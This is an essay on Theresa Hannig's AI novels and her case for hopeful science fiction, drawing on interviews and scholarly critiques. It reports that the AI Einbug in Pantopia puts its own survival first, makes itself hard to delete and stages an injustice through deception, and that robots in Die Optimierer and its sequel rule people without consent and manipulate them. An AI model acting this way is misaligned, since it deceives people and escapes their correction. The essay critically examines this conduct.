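# Theresa Hannig's case for hopeful stories about AI

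## Theresa Hannig and the warning in Die Optimierer

Theresa Hannig, born in Munich in 1984, is a German science fiction author who writes about artificial intelligence (AI), surveillance, climate change and the future of work. Her first novel, *Die Optimierer* ("The Optimisers", 2017), warns of a European state in which well-meaning machines run everyone's life. In the more hopeful *Pantopia* (2022), an AI helps two people found a world republic devoted to human rights. In interviews, Hannig argues that fiction about the future has become too dystopian and that writers should also imagine futures worth wanting, a view she came to after writing two dystopias herself.

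Hannig studied political science, philosophy and economics in Munich. According to Digitalcourage's page on *Die Optimierer*, she then worked as a software developer, a consultant for SAP business software, a manager of solar projects and a lighting designer. The novel's manuscript won the first Stefan Lübbe Prize in 2016, and the published book won the Seraph, a German award for fantastic literature, as the best debut of 2018. A sequel, *Die Unvollkommenen* ("The Imperfect"), came out in 2019, followed by a mystery thriller in 2021 and the novel *Parts Per Million* in 2024. A short biography, *Theresa Hannig*, also lists a Seraph for *Pantopia* and the 2023 Tassilo Culture Prize of the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung.

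Hannig also writes "Über Morgen" ("About Tomorrow", or "the day after tomorrow" when written as one word), a column for the Berlin newspaper taz. Every month, a time traveller visits the columnist with news of life a hundred years on. In *Waldbrandbekämpfung im Jahr 2126* (2026), the August column, people of the future prevent forest fires, most successfully with the "fire donkey". In *Berufswahl in der Zukunft* (2026), from December, the army and the skilled trades have no trouble finding recruits.

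A *utopia* is a story or plan of a society much better than the present one. Thomas More coined the word in 1516 from the Greek for "no place". In *Dystopische Strukturen in der Literatur des beginnenden 21. Jahrhunderts*, a Vienna thesis that analyses Hannig's first novel, Denise Mazurek (2020) notes that the word is probably also a pun on *eutopia*, "good place". A *dystopia* is a story of a society much worse than the present one, usually meant as a warning. Eva Jung-Gohlke (2021) explains in *Lehrerhandreichung DIE UNVOLLKOMMENEN von Theresa Hannig*, a teachers' guide to the sequel, that dystopian writers typically take a threatening trend of their day and follow it to its conclusion. In Hannig's novels, *strong AI* means a machine with general intelligence and self-awareness.

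### How the state of 2052 works

*Die Optimierer* is set in 2052 in the Bundesrepublik Europa, a federation of Germany, France, Poland and several neighbours that has sealed itself off from the rest of the world. Hannig explains its origins in a fictional chronicle, *Die Optimierer History* (2018). A world economic crisis breaks out in 2029, and the federation forms in 2031. It then introduces two packages of public health laws, all-day care and, in 2035, a "Blockwartgesetz", whose name recalls the block wardens who watched their neighbours for the Nazi party. Robots eventually govern the state that the crisis and these laws created, but Jung-Gohlke describes their takeover as more or less unnoticed.

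The federation has replaced capitalism with the *Optimalwohlökonomie*, the "optimal welfare economy", which depends on a contact lens available free to every citizen. The lens lays a half-transparent display over whatever the wearer is looking at, and people use it to work, shop, find their way and talk to each other. The data centres of the Agentur für Lebensberatung, an agency for life counselling, store everything the wearers see and hear, and the agency can follow in real time what the whole population is doing.

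The agency's advisers use these records to assign each citizen the place in society that suits them best. The official greeting is "Everyone in their place", and a system of social points governs conduct. The promise, as New Books in German's review, *The Optimisers*, describes it, is an economy in which everyone has a job that gives them the greatest satisfaction. But the advisers send people who fit no job, or who would do a job worse than a robot, into what the state calls "Kontemplation".

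Robots make all this affordable. The Basilei (singular Basileus) look almost exactly like people, never tire and never think a task beneath them. They do most of the simple and repetitive work, so the state can aim for the greatest possible welfare for all instead of the greatest profit, and it pays every citizen a basic income whether they work or not.

The police use the same data. The authorities keep statistics on who commits crimes against the state, in what circumstances, and what usually precedes them. When enough of those factors apply to one citizen, the police receive a "statistical warning" and can summon that person, who may have done nothing wrong.

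Hannig shows this order through Samson Freitag, an adviser in the agency and an ardent supporter of the system. Shortly before a promotion, he is accused of giving a client wrong advice, and his life starts to go wrong. Around the same time, his eye begins to reject the lens, and the pain forces him to take it out. Without it he can no longer receive messages, call a lift or open his own front door, because nobody has kept the manual controls. The police then count the missing lens as a refusal and add it to the other signs that he is drifting away from society. Each misfortune makes him look more dangerous and so leads to the next, without anyone needing to wish him harm.

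Martina Fischer is a young client of Samson's. He analyses her value to society and tells her that neither the state nor the economy needs her. Any robot can do any job better than she can. Her basic income would have kept her housed and fed, but she kills herself. The state then uses her as the model for a robot. Basilei have the looks, personality profiles and memories of real people who have died, and the household robot that Samson receives has Martina's. It tells him that some campaigners for robot rights would say it *is* Martina Fischer.

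Lars Schmeink, a scholar of science fiction, discusses both novels in *Der optimierte Mensch* (2020), an article that includes a long interview with Hannig. He sorts the novels' hopes and fears using a scheme by the researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who found that stories about AI tend to pair each hope with a matching fear. The hope for a life free of work is paired with the fear of becoming superfluous. Martina is a clear example because the robots that free everyone else from drudgery leave her without a role.

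The two cases support different complaints. Martina's death is a failure by the system's own standard, because an economy meant to serve everyone's welfare has produced despair. A defender could reply that the system needs better or kinder advisers. Samson fully consents to the system, yet loses everything as soon as he stops fitting its statistics. His case is harder to fix with such improvements, because a more accurate model of his behaviour would only have detected the change sooner.

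### Plato's rulers as robots

Hannig told Schmeink that she had studied political science to learn what holds the world together, but found the world just as complicated afterwards. So she wrote a story to try out an idea that had fascinated her as a student, the just state of Plato's *Republic*. She set it in 2052 to get around some technical problems. She had not planned to write a dystopia or to work in any particular genre.

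In Plato's city, philosophers rule because they know what is good, guardians defend the city and own nothing, and everyone else does the work that suits them. Hannig kept this arrangement but gave the upper ranks to machines. "Basileus" is Greek for king, and her Basilei are the philosopher-rulers. As she described them in the interview, they are superintelligent, want only the best for humanity, and for that reason rule people against their will, or at least without asking. They must be partly human to know what is best for humans, which is why they have the memories of the dead. They also know that they are limited, and Samson interests them because he has met every weak point of the system from the inside and can help them improve it.

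At the end of the novel Samson dies, and robots copy his mind onto a chip and install it in a new Basileus. The Basilei also see the system's flaws, and their remedy is to absorb the man those flaws have ruined. The ending therefore counts against defenders who want a better version of the same system.

The warning therefore differs from the familiar one about hostile machines. Hannig's rulers are well-meaning, highly intelligent and largely successful. The federation has hardly any crime or pollution, and no one has to work to survive, but the citizens have no say. They also find it difficult to object, because the state calls its statutes the "Good Laws", and a person who says that the Good Laws are bad seems to be talking nonsense. In her survey of the term "utopia", Mazurek recalls Karl Popper's view that utopias prepared totalitarian rule in the mind before anyone put it into practice.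 The novel gives that suspicion some support, since it begins with Plato's ideal state and ends with Samson on a chip.

*Die Unvollkommenen* continues the story in 2057. Samson's transfer has gone wrong. He has gained control over the other Basilei and destroyed most of them because their thinking did not match the optimal goals. Many citizens have replaced their lenses with implants, one of which can heighten or dampen emotions. Samson reads these people's thoughts and feelings and can make them feel anything from bliss to unbearable pain. He founds a religion with himself as its god and offers the faithful a virtual paradise, the "Pure Land", an idea Hannig borrowed from Buddhism. He has the heroine, Lila, fitted with the implants by force, and she tells him that he is tampering with people's brains to make them love him. At the end she receives the power to rule and uses it to erase all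 data and memories, which leaves the future of humans and robots open.

Samson the god is vain and kills, and he no longer resembles the disinterested rulers of the first book. But he uses machinery that the benevolent state built, and most of the people he rules accepted their implants willingly because they wanted to belong and to know everything.

Schmeink finds that in both novels every improvement to human beings requires a sacrifice, and people give up freedom for comfort. The lens is convenient for its wearer but lets the state see through the wearer's eye. To gain the immortality promised in the Pure Land, people must give up self-determination altogether. He sees the problem less in the technology than in who controls it, since wearers control neither the lens nor the implant.

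He also draws on Shoshana Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism, in which companies collect data on people's behaviour and sell predictions of what they will do next. He argues that Hannig adds the idea that a state can do this too, for control instead of profit.

*Optimize Your Life! Work, Automation, and Instrumentarianism in Contemporary German Utopian Literature* (2023), an article in the journal Utopian Studies, compares *Die Optimierer* with *QualityLand*, Marc-Uwe Kling's novel about another society run on data. The article argues that society in both books is highly individualised and that power works through attention to each individual, whereas readers of older dystopias expect a state that crushes individuality. This kind of power is called "instrumentarian", and it uses data and automation to shape what citizens do for the benefit of the system. The two fictional economies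 work differently but have much the same result.

This reading conflicts slightly with Hannig's own, in which the Basilei want the best for people and don't serve a separate interest of the system. In the novel, though, citizens would find it hard to tell the difference, because the state decides what counts as their welfare, so whatever serves its plan also counts as good for them.

Schmeink concludes that the novels take no clear side for or against real AI and leave readers to weigh a range of positions. This conclusion holds for the robots, whose claim to be persons Hannig treats with sympathy, but it seems too cautious about surveillance, since it is hard to find anything in either book in the state's favor.

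### What Hannig thought of real AI in 2020

In the interview, published in June 2020, Hannig rejected surveillance in any form. She would not have a voice assistant at home because she regarded them as bugging devices. A few weeks earlier, however, she had installed WhatsApp under protest because her family could no longer accept how much doing without it cut them off from other people. Samson faces a harsher version of this problem when he takes out his lens. In both cases, no law requires people to use the technology, but life without it gets steadily harder.

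Hannig had no doubt that automation would sooner or later take a great many jobs. She had believed her own was safe until she read a story that GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, had written about the discovery of unicorns, and found it logical, interesting and funny. She said that someone will do whatever is possible and promises a profit. Once those jobs were gone, she thought, a welfare system built around full employment would make no sense. She saw no way around an unconditional basic income, both to keep the peace and to share out the income robots generate. Her novel shows the limit of that remedy, because the Bundesrepublik Europa already pays a basic income and it does nothing for Martina, who wanted to be needed. Hannig did not discuss this problem with Schmeink.

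Hannig was firm that nobody should build machines that can feel and suffer. She pointed to animals, saying that the earth is already full of sensitive nonhuman beings and "we are terrible to them". She thought humans would try everything they could on a feeling machine, so she hoped any future AI would be lucky enough to be unable to suffer. An engineer in *Die Unvollkommenen* reaches the same conclusion too late, calling it a grave mistake to have given the Basilei a human capacity for pain.

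Hannig was close to fatalistic about machines more intelligent than people. She retold a story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem in which a scientist creates a being of a higher order and destroys it in fright. The being stays calm because it knows that someone will make it again. Hannig said the beauty of the story is that it is true. She said real AI might still be centuries away but could one day surpass us, and then we could only hope that it was well disposed to us, or that we at least did not get in its way. By December 2026, AI agents were often completing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

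## Hannig's case for writing hopeful futures

Hannig published *Pantopia* in 2022, two years after her interview with Schmeink. She gave her fullest explanation of why she wrote a utopia in January 2024, when Henning Breuer, a professor of business and media psychology in Berlin, interviewed her for a project on how companies can help build a more sustainable economy. ISPIM, an international society for innovation managers, released the conversation as a podcast. The transcript, Breuer's *Sustainability Foresight and Science Fiction* (2024), is mostly about climate, markets and storytelling. AI comes up once, when Breuer mentions the strong AI that calculates prices in the novel, but Hannig does not discuss it. Her argument is about stories of the future in general.

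### Too many ends of the world

Hannig told Breuer that roughly 80 or 90 percent of science fiction is dystopian. She said disaster is fairly easy to write and thrilling to watch, and that people keep paying to see the world end, whether by meteorite, giant wave, zombies or pandemic. She called this "disaster porn". She also said that whenever people talk about the future, they talk about destroying the Earth, and she thinks science fiction has contributed to that habit.

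Hannig guessed the percentage in conversation, and her examples are mostly disaster stories, which are not quite dystopias. Her complaint is stronger against a film about a meteorite, which need not explore how a society goes wrong, than against her own first novel, *Die Optimierer*, which explores this at length.

She did not explain to Breuer what harm this gloom does. The most likely answer is in her earlier interview with Schmeink, where she talked about reading from *Die Optimierer* in schools. Some of the teenagers knew a lot about surveillance, while others had only a vague sense of threat. She warned them against the "ewiges eh", the "eternal anyway": I can't change anything anyway, there's no point anyway, it's always been like this anyway. That attitude starts to look sensible if nearly every story about the future ends in ruin, whereas a hopeful story can at least show that there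 is something to work towards.

However, the book she took into those classrooms was a dystopia. She used it to get pupils talking about new laws and the value of their own data, and then urged them to take part in politics. A warning can evidently serve as a call to action, at least when its author is there to say what to do next. Hannig cited no studies of readers that would show whether it also does so for someone reading alone.

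Hannig had been hoping for a change for some years and thought she saw one in 2023, when more utopian novels appeared under the label *solarpunk*. Solarpunk is science fiction about societies that run on renewable energy and live within nature's limits. The name plays on cyberpunk, a genre about powerful corporations and computer networks that took shape in the 1980s. Hannig described cyberpunk as a little dystopian but not all terrible, and solarpunk as a little utopian but not perfect. Solarpunk offers a glimpse of a future that still has human beings in it. This modest standard is useful because a writer can meet it without pretending that every problem has gone away.

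### Why stories matter, and what she said about AI

In 2020, Hannig explained to Schmeink why she thinks stories have so much influence. She said that in a hundred years, nobody affected by even the most powerful ruler today will be alive, while stories can last for thousands of years and travel around the world. She also drew on the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argues that humans differ from other animals mainly in their ability to invent ideas and stories that let large groups cooperate. Even single words matter, she said, because it makes an enormous difference whether someone thinks about the "climate catastrophe" or the "climate swindle".

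She concluded that artists bear some responsibility for technology, because their ideas can inspire engineers and their stories can shape the thinking that leads people to accept or reject an invention. That influence could also make people comfortable with a bad invention. Hannig's answer in 2020 was that stories should be as diverse as possible, so that readers do not get the same material rehashed and can see the world from positions that their birth, age or upbringing would otherwise close to them.

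This fits with what she said four years later. If most science fiction is dark, anyone who wants variety should want more hopeful books. But the same argument would favour warnings if the market were full of cheerful utopias.

Hannig told Schmeink that some people feared AI would seize power over the world, while others saw no harm in letting clever algorithms analyse their data. She thought one had to use drastic scenarios to interest people at all, but without sounding too much like science fiction, and to inform people without frightening them. She praised Katharina Zweig, a professor of socioinformatics in Kaiserslautern who explains AI to the public, and said that sound information was the best protection against prejudice.

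That is advice on informing people, not a demand for hopeful stories about AI, and it leaves plenty of room for warnings. That demand follows only if one applies her general argument of 2024 to AI, as she did in practice by writing *Pantopia*.

### Writing further ahead than scientists

Hannig also argued that novelists can look further ahead than researchers. She told Breuer that a scientist can say what will probably happen in the next two years but risks losing credibility by predicting what will happen in five. An author can ask what might happen by then and think about it at leisure.

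In *science fiction prototyping*, a company or public body commissions stories that use this freedom to explore what a technology or social change might lead to. In the projects Hannig described, several authors each wrote a story based on the same set of rules, inventions or social developments, then discussed it with the scientists. Because the stories shared more or less the same facts, ideas could "ping-pong" between them and lead to further scenarios.

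One of her clients was BSH, the household appliance maker that Bosch and Siemens founded. The company had a set of *personas*, invented customers who represent typical users when designers plan a product. Hannig wrote a story about these people 15 years in the future. She had to keep to some basic facts about them but could invent their pasts, relationships, conflicts and adventures. She says the story gave the designers and engineers things to think about that nobody had raised in earlier discussions. This may be because a persona is only a list of traits, and a writer has to decide what that person does when something goes wrong.

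She did not say whether BSH ever built anything as a result, and she was describing work she enjoyed and was hired to do. She said that authors are driven by their own profit but not the company's, which she thought gives them an outsider's freedom. Breuer disagreed with her about scientists. He thought they can study the distant future too, if they disclose how they arrive at their assumptions and involve the people concerned. He saw fiction's strength more in conveying what a future would look, feel and even smell like.

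Public bodies have continued to commission such work. The Cyberagentur, a German federal agency for cybersecurity research, has engaged Jens Hüttenberger as author in residence to write a novel about how quantum computers might change society. The agency wants to draw attention to new technologies, according to *Der Autor, der aus Quantenphysik Science Fiction macht* (2026), an interview with Hüttenberger. His novel is therefore closer to public relations than the BSH project, whose main readers were the company's own staff.

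Hannig also argued that people who read a lot of science fiction might be better prepared for the future. She did not claim that science fiction predicts the future, only that whatever happens has possibly already occurred in one of its many stories. Another author had made a stronger claim at a conference on the future of work during the Covid-19 pandemic. When a local politician said how much recent developments had surprised him, the author replied that he would not have been surprised if he had read science fiction. Hannig's argument is a good one for imagining many futures, including those in the pandemic stories she had just listed as disaster porn, but it gives no particular reason to imagine hopeful ones.

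### A world price instead of a superhero

Before writing *Pantopia*, Hannig asked herself how to save the world without superheroes, using processes and strategies that already exist. If someone had to step forward and say "Follow me", she told Breuer, the result would be a kind of dictatorship and no longer a utopia. Human rights had to be non-negotiable, and the system had to be a democracy. She then had to work out how to steer people towards acting rationally and for the good of the whole world without forcing them.

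She found her answer in the market. She reasoned that people already try to get the best for themselves, but do so short-sightedly because prices leave out much of the social and environmental damage that products cause. In the novel, every product therefore has a *world price* that includes this damage.

Her example was a steak. It costs $10, and the buyer enjoys it as much as something worth $12, so buying it brings a gain of $2. But the buyer has ignored the natural disasters and the shortages of food, water and clean air that lie ahead. Hannig gave no figure for this damage, so suppose that it comes to $5. The world price is then $15, which is more than the steak is worth to the buyer, and the purchase stops. If the damage is only $1, the steak costs $11 and the buyer still takes it. The purchase goes ahead as long as

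$$10 + \text{damage} < 12,$$

that is, as long as the damage stays below $2. At today's price, a steak that does $5 of damage leaves the world $3 worse off, because the buyer's gain of $2 is smaller than the harm.

Hannig attributed the mistake to people not knowing what is rational for them. This seems to be only half of the problem. The $5 of damage is spread over billions of people and many years, so the buyer's own share is a tiny fraction of a cent. A selfish buyer who knew all the facts would still eat the steak. Labels and information campaigns would therefore not be enough, while the world price works because the buyer has to pay it.

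Economists call this a tax on external costs, which are costs that fall on people other than the buyer and the seller. It is also known as a Pigouvian tax, after the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou, who set out the reasoning in 1920. A carbon tax covers one kind of damage, whereas Hannig's world price would cover all kinds, for every product and service. Breuer added that the extra money could pay for better alternatives. A wasteful way of travelling to Munich would cost much more than an efficient one, and the extra money would help fund the efficient one.

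The main attraction of this scheme is that nobody forbids anything. Under the world price, people can still buy the steak if they want it badly enough, whereas in the Optimalwohlökonomie of *Die Optimierer*, an agency decides where each citizen belongs. But this freedom is worth more to the rich. A wealthy diner who would happily pay $30 for the steak will keep buying it at $15.

The outcome also depends on who sets the damage figure. Our buyer would buy the steak if the figure were $1.90 but not if it were $2.10. Measurement alone cannot determine the figure, because someone has to decide how much harm to future generations counts compared with harm today, and whether the suffering of the cattle counts at all. In the novel, the strong AI, Einbug, calculates the figures. Hannig wanted to do without a leader who claims to know what is going on, but whoever sets these figures influences every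 purchase in the world.

Such a price would also be hard to introduce, as Hannig knows from sitting on her city's council. The council has discussed planting trees and making more room for pedestrians to keep the city cool as the climate warms. Small businesses objected because they feared that customers would stay away if they could not park. Hannig said the butcher and the baker think about how many people will park outside tomorrow, not about the next ten years. A world price would correct what these people pay, but someone would first have to persuade them to vote for it.

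In 2020 Hannig told Schmeink that capitalism had reached its final phase, and she hoped that millions of people would soon take to the streets to demand a sustainable circular economy. In *Pantopia* she instead kept the market and changed the prices. Once the system is in place, it works without millions of people having to become wiser or kinder, which makes the utopia easier to believe in.

### The Dresden audience and Parts Per Million

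When Hannig presented *Pantopia* at a 2022 conference in Dresden, in the former East Germany, the audience was sceptical and told her, "We've already done this." Hannig grew up in West Germany and had known little about East German science fiction, which she later discussed with the futurist Karlheinz Steinmüller. As she now understands it, much of that fiction was utopian because the state taught that everyone was on the way to a better future and only had to work together. When East Germany collapsed, people were so disappointed that they wanted nothing more to do with such promises, and its science fiction turned to dystopia. Science fiction in West Germany and the English-speaking countries had turned to dystopia without what she called the "utopian detour".

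*Pantopia* answers part of this objection. Hannig insisted on human rights and democracy, and the world price does not require anyone to believe in a doctrine. A novel is also very different from an official promise, because people are free to ignore it. But the Dresden audience had a reason for gloom that her account of disaster porn leaves out. They had turned away from utopia because they had lived under a failed one, and enjoyment of catastrophe stories had little to do with it. Readers like these may suspect that anyone offering them a hopeful story wants something from them.

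Hannig seemed to have doubts of her own. Her next novel, *Parts Per Million* (2024), is about climate activism that turns into terrorism. She described it to Breuer as "pretty harsh" and as perhaps the logical step after *Pantopia*. She said that the vision comes first, then reality hits and one realises that the world won't be utopian in the end. In her view, people need to discuss other scenarios too, even if they are less likeable.

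This narrows her case for utopias but does not contradict it. She was not promising that things will turn out well, and she did not want hopeful books to replace the harsh ones. It also suggests a risk she did not mention. If *Pantopia* convinces a reader that a just world is within reach, that reader may find it even harder to watch a council argue about parking spaces.

### News from the next century

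Hannig uses her regular column in taz to practise what she recommends. The time traveller usually brings news of one improvement per column. In December 2024, taz ran her column on houses with walls of hops and insulation made from fungi, and in October 2025 one on a "crawling society" in which people no longer need wheelchairs. In *Könnte in 100 Jahren eine neue Sprache existieren* (2026), the internet gives people new ways to connect. In *Mitbestimmung und Alter* (2026), an 18-year-old voter gets 83 votes, so that young people finally have a say. In the December 2026 column on careers, which Hannig subtitled "two years of getting to know each other", people leave their bubbles.

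Many of these ideas are partly jokes. For example, in June 2026 taz published her report that the FDP, Germany's pro-business liberal party, would build a base on the moon. The humour helps with a problem Breuer had raised, that utopian novels easily sound naive. Readers can start to wonder why the young have so little influence without believing in the 83 votes.

AI is not the main subject of any of these columns, although the short biography *Theresa Hannig* lists it among the themes of her fiction and her column. She comes closest to her old subject in a piece that taz published in April 2024. In it, politicians a hundred years from now are under constant surveillance because today's politicians talk nonsense or claim that they cannot remember. Hannig dislikes surveillance, but here she reverses the arrangement in *Die Optimierer* so that politicians can no longer hide.

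In the hopeful future of *Weltrettung im Jahr 2126* (2026), the September column, humanity has given up its self-destructive habits. The time traveller Felix explains that people learned to do so by watching the whole world end in a simulation run by quantum computers. The headline calls this the "World Destruction Games".

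## Is the AI-run society in Pantopia a good one?

In *Pantopia* (2022), two young programmers, Patricia Jung and Henry Shevek, write software meant to trade on the stock exchange by itself and beat the market. An error in the code turns it into the world's first strong AI. At first Patricia notices only a bug she cannot track down, which is why the AI is called Einbug. In the acknowledgements, Hannig credits a talk by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach with shaping much of the character. She also thanks a professor who stood by her in her last university seminar, when she had declared the "realistic utopia" doomed to fail.

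### From survival to human rights

Patricia and Henry give Einbug access to everything on the internet and agree to delete it if something goes wrong. Einbug makes its own survival its main goal. It soon realises that it depends on people, and concludes that the world must change radically for humanity to survive. Einbug still needs people in the prologue, which it narrates long after the republic has succeeded. Its main computers stand in Antarctica, where the cold cools the processors and no state owns the land, and thirty-nine engineers live there to maintain them.

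Its second argument comes from Immanuel Kant, as Aleksandra Burdziej (2025) explains in *Utopische Verheissung oder dystopischer Alptraum*. It starts from the idea that a thinking being must regard itself as free, because otherwise it could not claim its thoughts as its own. Kant derived morality from reason alone, so moral laws hold for every being that can reason, human or not. Einbug can reason, so it must act only on principles that it could want as laws for all rational beings. It reads the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights as Kant's ethics put into practice, and therefore accepts those rights as binding and demands them for itself too.

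The first argument would no longer apply once robots could repair the servers, but the second would still hold. Hannig never makes Einbug choose between them. In *Harmonisches Zusammenleben dank der KI*, published in the Łódź yearbook *Convivium* in 2025, Carme Bescansa points out that self-interest and the common good always coincide in the novel, which she finds a little too soothing.

Einbug also thinks people behave badly because they have always had too few resources and too little information. It compares each person to a well-written program that does its best with what it has. The republic therefore gives people money through a basic income and information through the world price. Einbug calls this reprogramming humanity with the help of money.

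### The rules of the republic

The members of Pantopia call themselves *Archen* because they rule themselves. They must all follow twelve principles that draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The republic rejects violence and may not make or sell weapons. Any rational being may join but must also join Pantopia's financial system, which pays the basic income into each member's account every month. Laws may restrict individual freedom only where it conflicts with the principles.

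Any member can propose a law at any time. Software first checks whether the proposal is plausible, workable and consistent, and then the members must vote on it. The more local the problem, the smaller the group that votes. Members can still appoint representatives, but only for a limited time and area. Every member can inspect the administration, its procedures and its decisions.

The software check resembles an existing practice in Germany, where the justice ministry examines the government's bills for conflicts with the constitution and other laws. Checking consistency is fairly technical, but plausibility leaves far more room for judgement. If the software rated a world without Einbug as implausible, it could block a proposal to switch Einbug off before anyone had voted on it. It therefore matters a great deal whether members can overrule the software, or at least change it.

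The table sets these rules beside the Optimalwohlökonomie of *Die Optimierer*.

| | Optimalwohlökonomie | Pantopia |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Advisers assign people their places, and the Basilei rule over everyone | Members vote on laws, software checks the proposals, and Einbug calculates prices |
| Who consented | The Basilei never asked | Each member chooses to join, but the old states dissolve for everyone |
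| What the system watches | Everything citizens see and hear through the lens | The damage that products cause; members can also watch the administration |
| People without work | They receive a basic income and the state sends them into "Kontemplation" | They receive a basic income and can work, or not, as they like |
| Who can leave | The federation has sealed itself off, and daily life requires the lens | People may choose their system, but in the end no other is left |

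Pantopia does better in every row, though by varying margins. Consent is real for the early members, who join while their own states still exist, but it means less for those who hold out. Burdziej asks whether a lack of alternatives is already a kind of compulsion, and the last row gives some reason to take her question seriously. Article 13 of the Universal Declaration grants everyone the right to leave any country, but that right is of little use when one republic covers the whole world.

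Surveillance is also less settled than the table suggests. Einbug has read everything on the internet and predicts what people will do. It knows far more than any voice assistant, though Hannig would not have even a voice assistant in her home in 2020. None of the principles Burdziej lists limits what Einbug may know about people. The Universal Declaration does protect privacy, in Article 12, so a member who wanted to restrict Einbug would have a legal argument.

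### Why one book warns and the other hopes

The main difference between the two novels' societies is that the Optimalwohlökonomie judges people, while Pantopia judges products. Both have a well-meaning machine and a basic income. In *Die Optimierer*, Samson tells Martina that nobody needs her. In *Pantopia*, Einbug's programs add €35 in tax to a T-shirt that a discount shop sells for €5, and the buyer can pay or choose another shirt. The tax may be wrong, but it is not a judgment of anyone's worth.

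Members of Pantopia can also see the rules they live under and vote to change them. A member who suffers from a bad law can propose a better one the same day. Citizens of the federation have no say, and Samson's misfortunes only count as further evidence against him.

Hannig also tries to answer the problem that Martina's death raised, which is that money does not make a person feel needed. In the prologue, Einbug describes a second currency of affection and recognition that becomes more important as people stop worrying about money. This is plausible for people who have a family and neighbours to work for. But Martina had too little affection and recognition, and the republic cannot provide them as it provides money.

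Some of the difference between the two societies comes from how Hannig tells their stories. She shows the federation through Samson, whom it ruins, but first shows the finished republic through Einbug, who invented it. A Basileus could have written an equally contented prologue about a federation with hardly any crime or pollution.

### The benevolent dictator

Hannig wanted a utopia without a dictator, but Burdziej thinks she still ended up with a dictator, though a benevolent one. Burdziej says that Einbug has the attributes of a god and that its first words in the prologue, "I am Einbug", echo the opening of the Ten Commandments.

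Her best evidence is what Einbug does to Patricia. Einbug had calculated the whole course of events in advance. It expected that people would need a hero before they could feel attached to the republic, so its plan required the police to arrest Patricia and someone to rescue her. The plan also included a traitor, whom Patricia calls a "Judas". Bescansa adds that Einbug induces Mikkel Seemann, the man Patricia loves, to hand her over. People around the world then protest to demand her release, and the protests bring down the old order. The protesters are peaceful and sincere, but Einbug has staged the injustice that sets them off, so a republic founded on consent wins through deception.

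Burdziej also notes that opponents of Pantopia appear only as warlords and religious extremists. Near the end of the novel, we learn that they will probably turn to terror because it is in their nature, "but they will die out". This contradicts an earlier claim that nobody is born a criminal and that bad circumstances make people bad. The novel also leaves out everyone who might reject Pantopia for peaceful reasons, such as a believer who wants to live under religious law, or someone from Hannig's Dresden audience who is tired of republics with a plan for humanity. Hannig has therefore not tested her utopia on the people who would find it hardest to accept, although this does not show that Einbug is a dictator.

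Burdziej's third piece of evidence is weaker. In the prologue, Einbug promises to explain why a non-human artificial intelligence was necessary for Pantopia. Burdziej finds this deeply dystopian because it implies that people cannot organise a just world themselves. But Einbug is describing its own achievement, and readers need not believe it. The claim can also be read more modestly. A program can work out all the damage done in producing a loaf of bread, which no shopper can, and needing a machine for that is no more humiliating than needing one for a weather forecast.

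Hannig has Einbug deny several times that it is a ruler. Einbug says that it only coordinates complex processes and makes recommendations, that the republic has no world government, and that nobody may rise above the other members, "not even I". Any dictator could give such assurances, so the members' votes are better evidence. On this evidence, Burdziej's description fits the founding of Pantopia much better than the republic that follows.

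She compares Einbug to the sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, to whom people give up some freedom in return for peace. She compares the members' votes to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's idea that people stay free by obeying laws they have made together. Einbug is even more like the lawgiver in Rousseau's *Social Contract*. Rousseau thought a people needs a lawgiver to start it off, a superior intelligence who understands human passions without feeling any, and that it would take gods to give laws to human beings. But his lawgiver must have no power to govern afterwards, whereas Einbug goes on calculating everyone's prices for a century.

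Einbug wants to build the republic's law on Kant's essay *Zum ewigen Frieden* ("Perpetual Peace", 1795), but Kant would have had doubts about the republic too. In the essay he settled for a league of free states, partly because he feared that a single power over all of them would become a soulless despotism.

### A technical fix for politics

Burdziej reads the novel as a plea for *technological solutionism*, the belief that every human problem has a technical fix. The term comes from the writer Evgeny Morozov, who objects that political and moral conflicts are not technical faults and that technical fixes often treat symptoms. An algorithm that deletes hateful comments, for example, doesn't address why people write them. Morozov also thinks that solutionists partly invent the problems they solve. Burdziej's example is the fitness tracker, which makes unmeasured steps a problem for people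 who were living healthily without it.

This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the world price, because climate damage is a real problem and a tax that makes polluters pay for it deals with a cause. It applies more to the abolition of parliaments. In the novel, delegating decisions to politicians was a workaround for slow communication, and now that everyone is online, the technology to replace it is "available" and merely has to be used. But parliaments do more than pass on votes. Their members spend months on a bill, bargain over it, and answer for the result at the next election. An opposition also has the time and staff to find out what the government is doing, which a voter with a full-time job lacks even if every document is public.

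### A more sympathetic reading

Bescansa reads the novel through *convivialism*, a movement concerned with how people can live together without destroying each other or nature. Its first manifesto appeared in French in 2013. Adloff and Costa write in *Konvivialismus 2.0* that readers in Germany took it up mainly in debates about civil society, sustainability and an economy beyond growth. Pantopia shares the movement's goals, since it is a peaceful world community that protects nature and human rights. But its methods differ, because money and markets remain central and the change comes from above. The philosopher Ivan Illich, on whom convivialists draw, wanted communities to decide democratically how far their own tools and institutions should grow.

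Even so, Bescansa gives Hannig credit for taking people as they are. The second manifesto of 2020 demands that people master their boundless striving, whereas Hannig lets them go on striving but changes which behavior benefits them. Henry explains in the novel that Pantopia does not require anyone to be good. It is enough to follow the rules out of self-interest, because cheating leaves people worse off than cooperating. Kant similarly wrote in *Zum ewigen Frieden* that even a nation of devils could set up a state if they were intelligent.

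Bescansa worries that this leaves little room for freedom, because a choice between good and bad means less if the good option is also the profitable one. That seems too strict, since people do not lose their freedom when honesty is profitable, and members of Pantopia can still buy the wasteful product at its full price. Her other objection is more serious. Kant held that rational beings have dignity and that nobody may treat them merely as a means. Einbug claims this dignity for itself but steers people by their emotions and factors even their willingness to make sacrifices into its calculations.

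The novel offers a partial defence of its AI-run society. Patricia and Henry can delete Einbug at first, so it starts out under some human control. By the time of the prologue, however, it has backups all over the world and would be much harder to delete. A hundred years after the revolution, Einbug is near its end and thinks it is time for others to take its place. It looks back calmly on its life as "an equal among equals". An AI that steps aside is clearly better than one that clings to power, but Einbug itself chooses when to step aside.

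### Would a reasoning machine be good?

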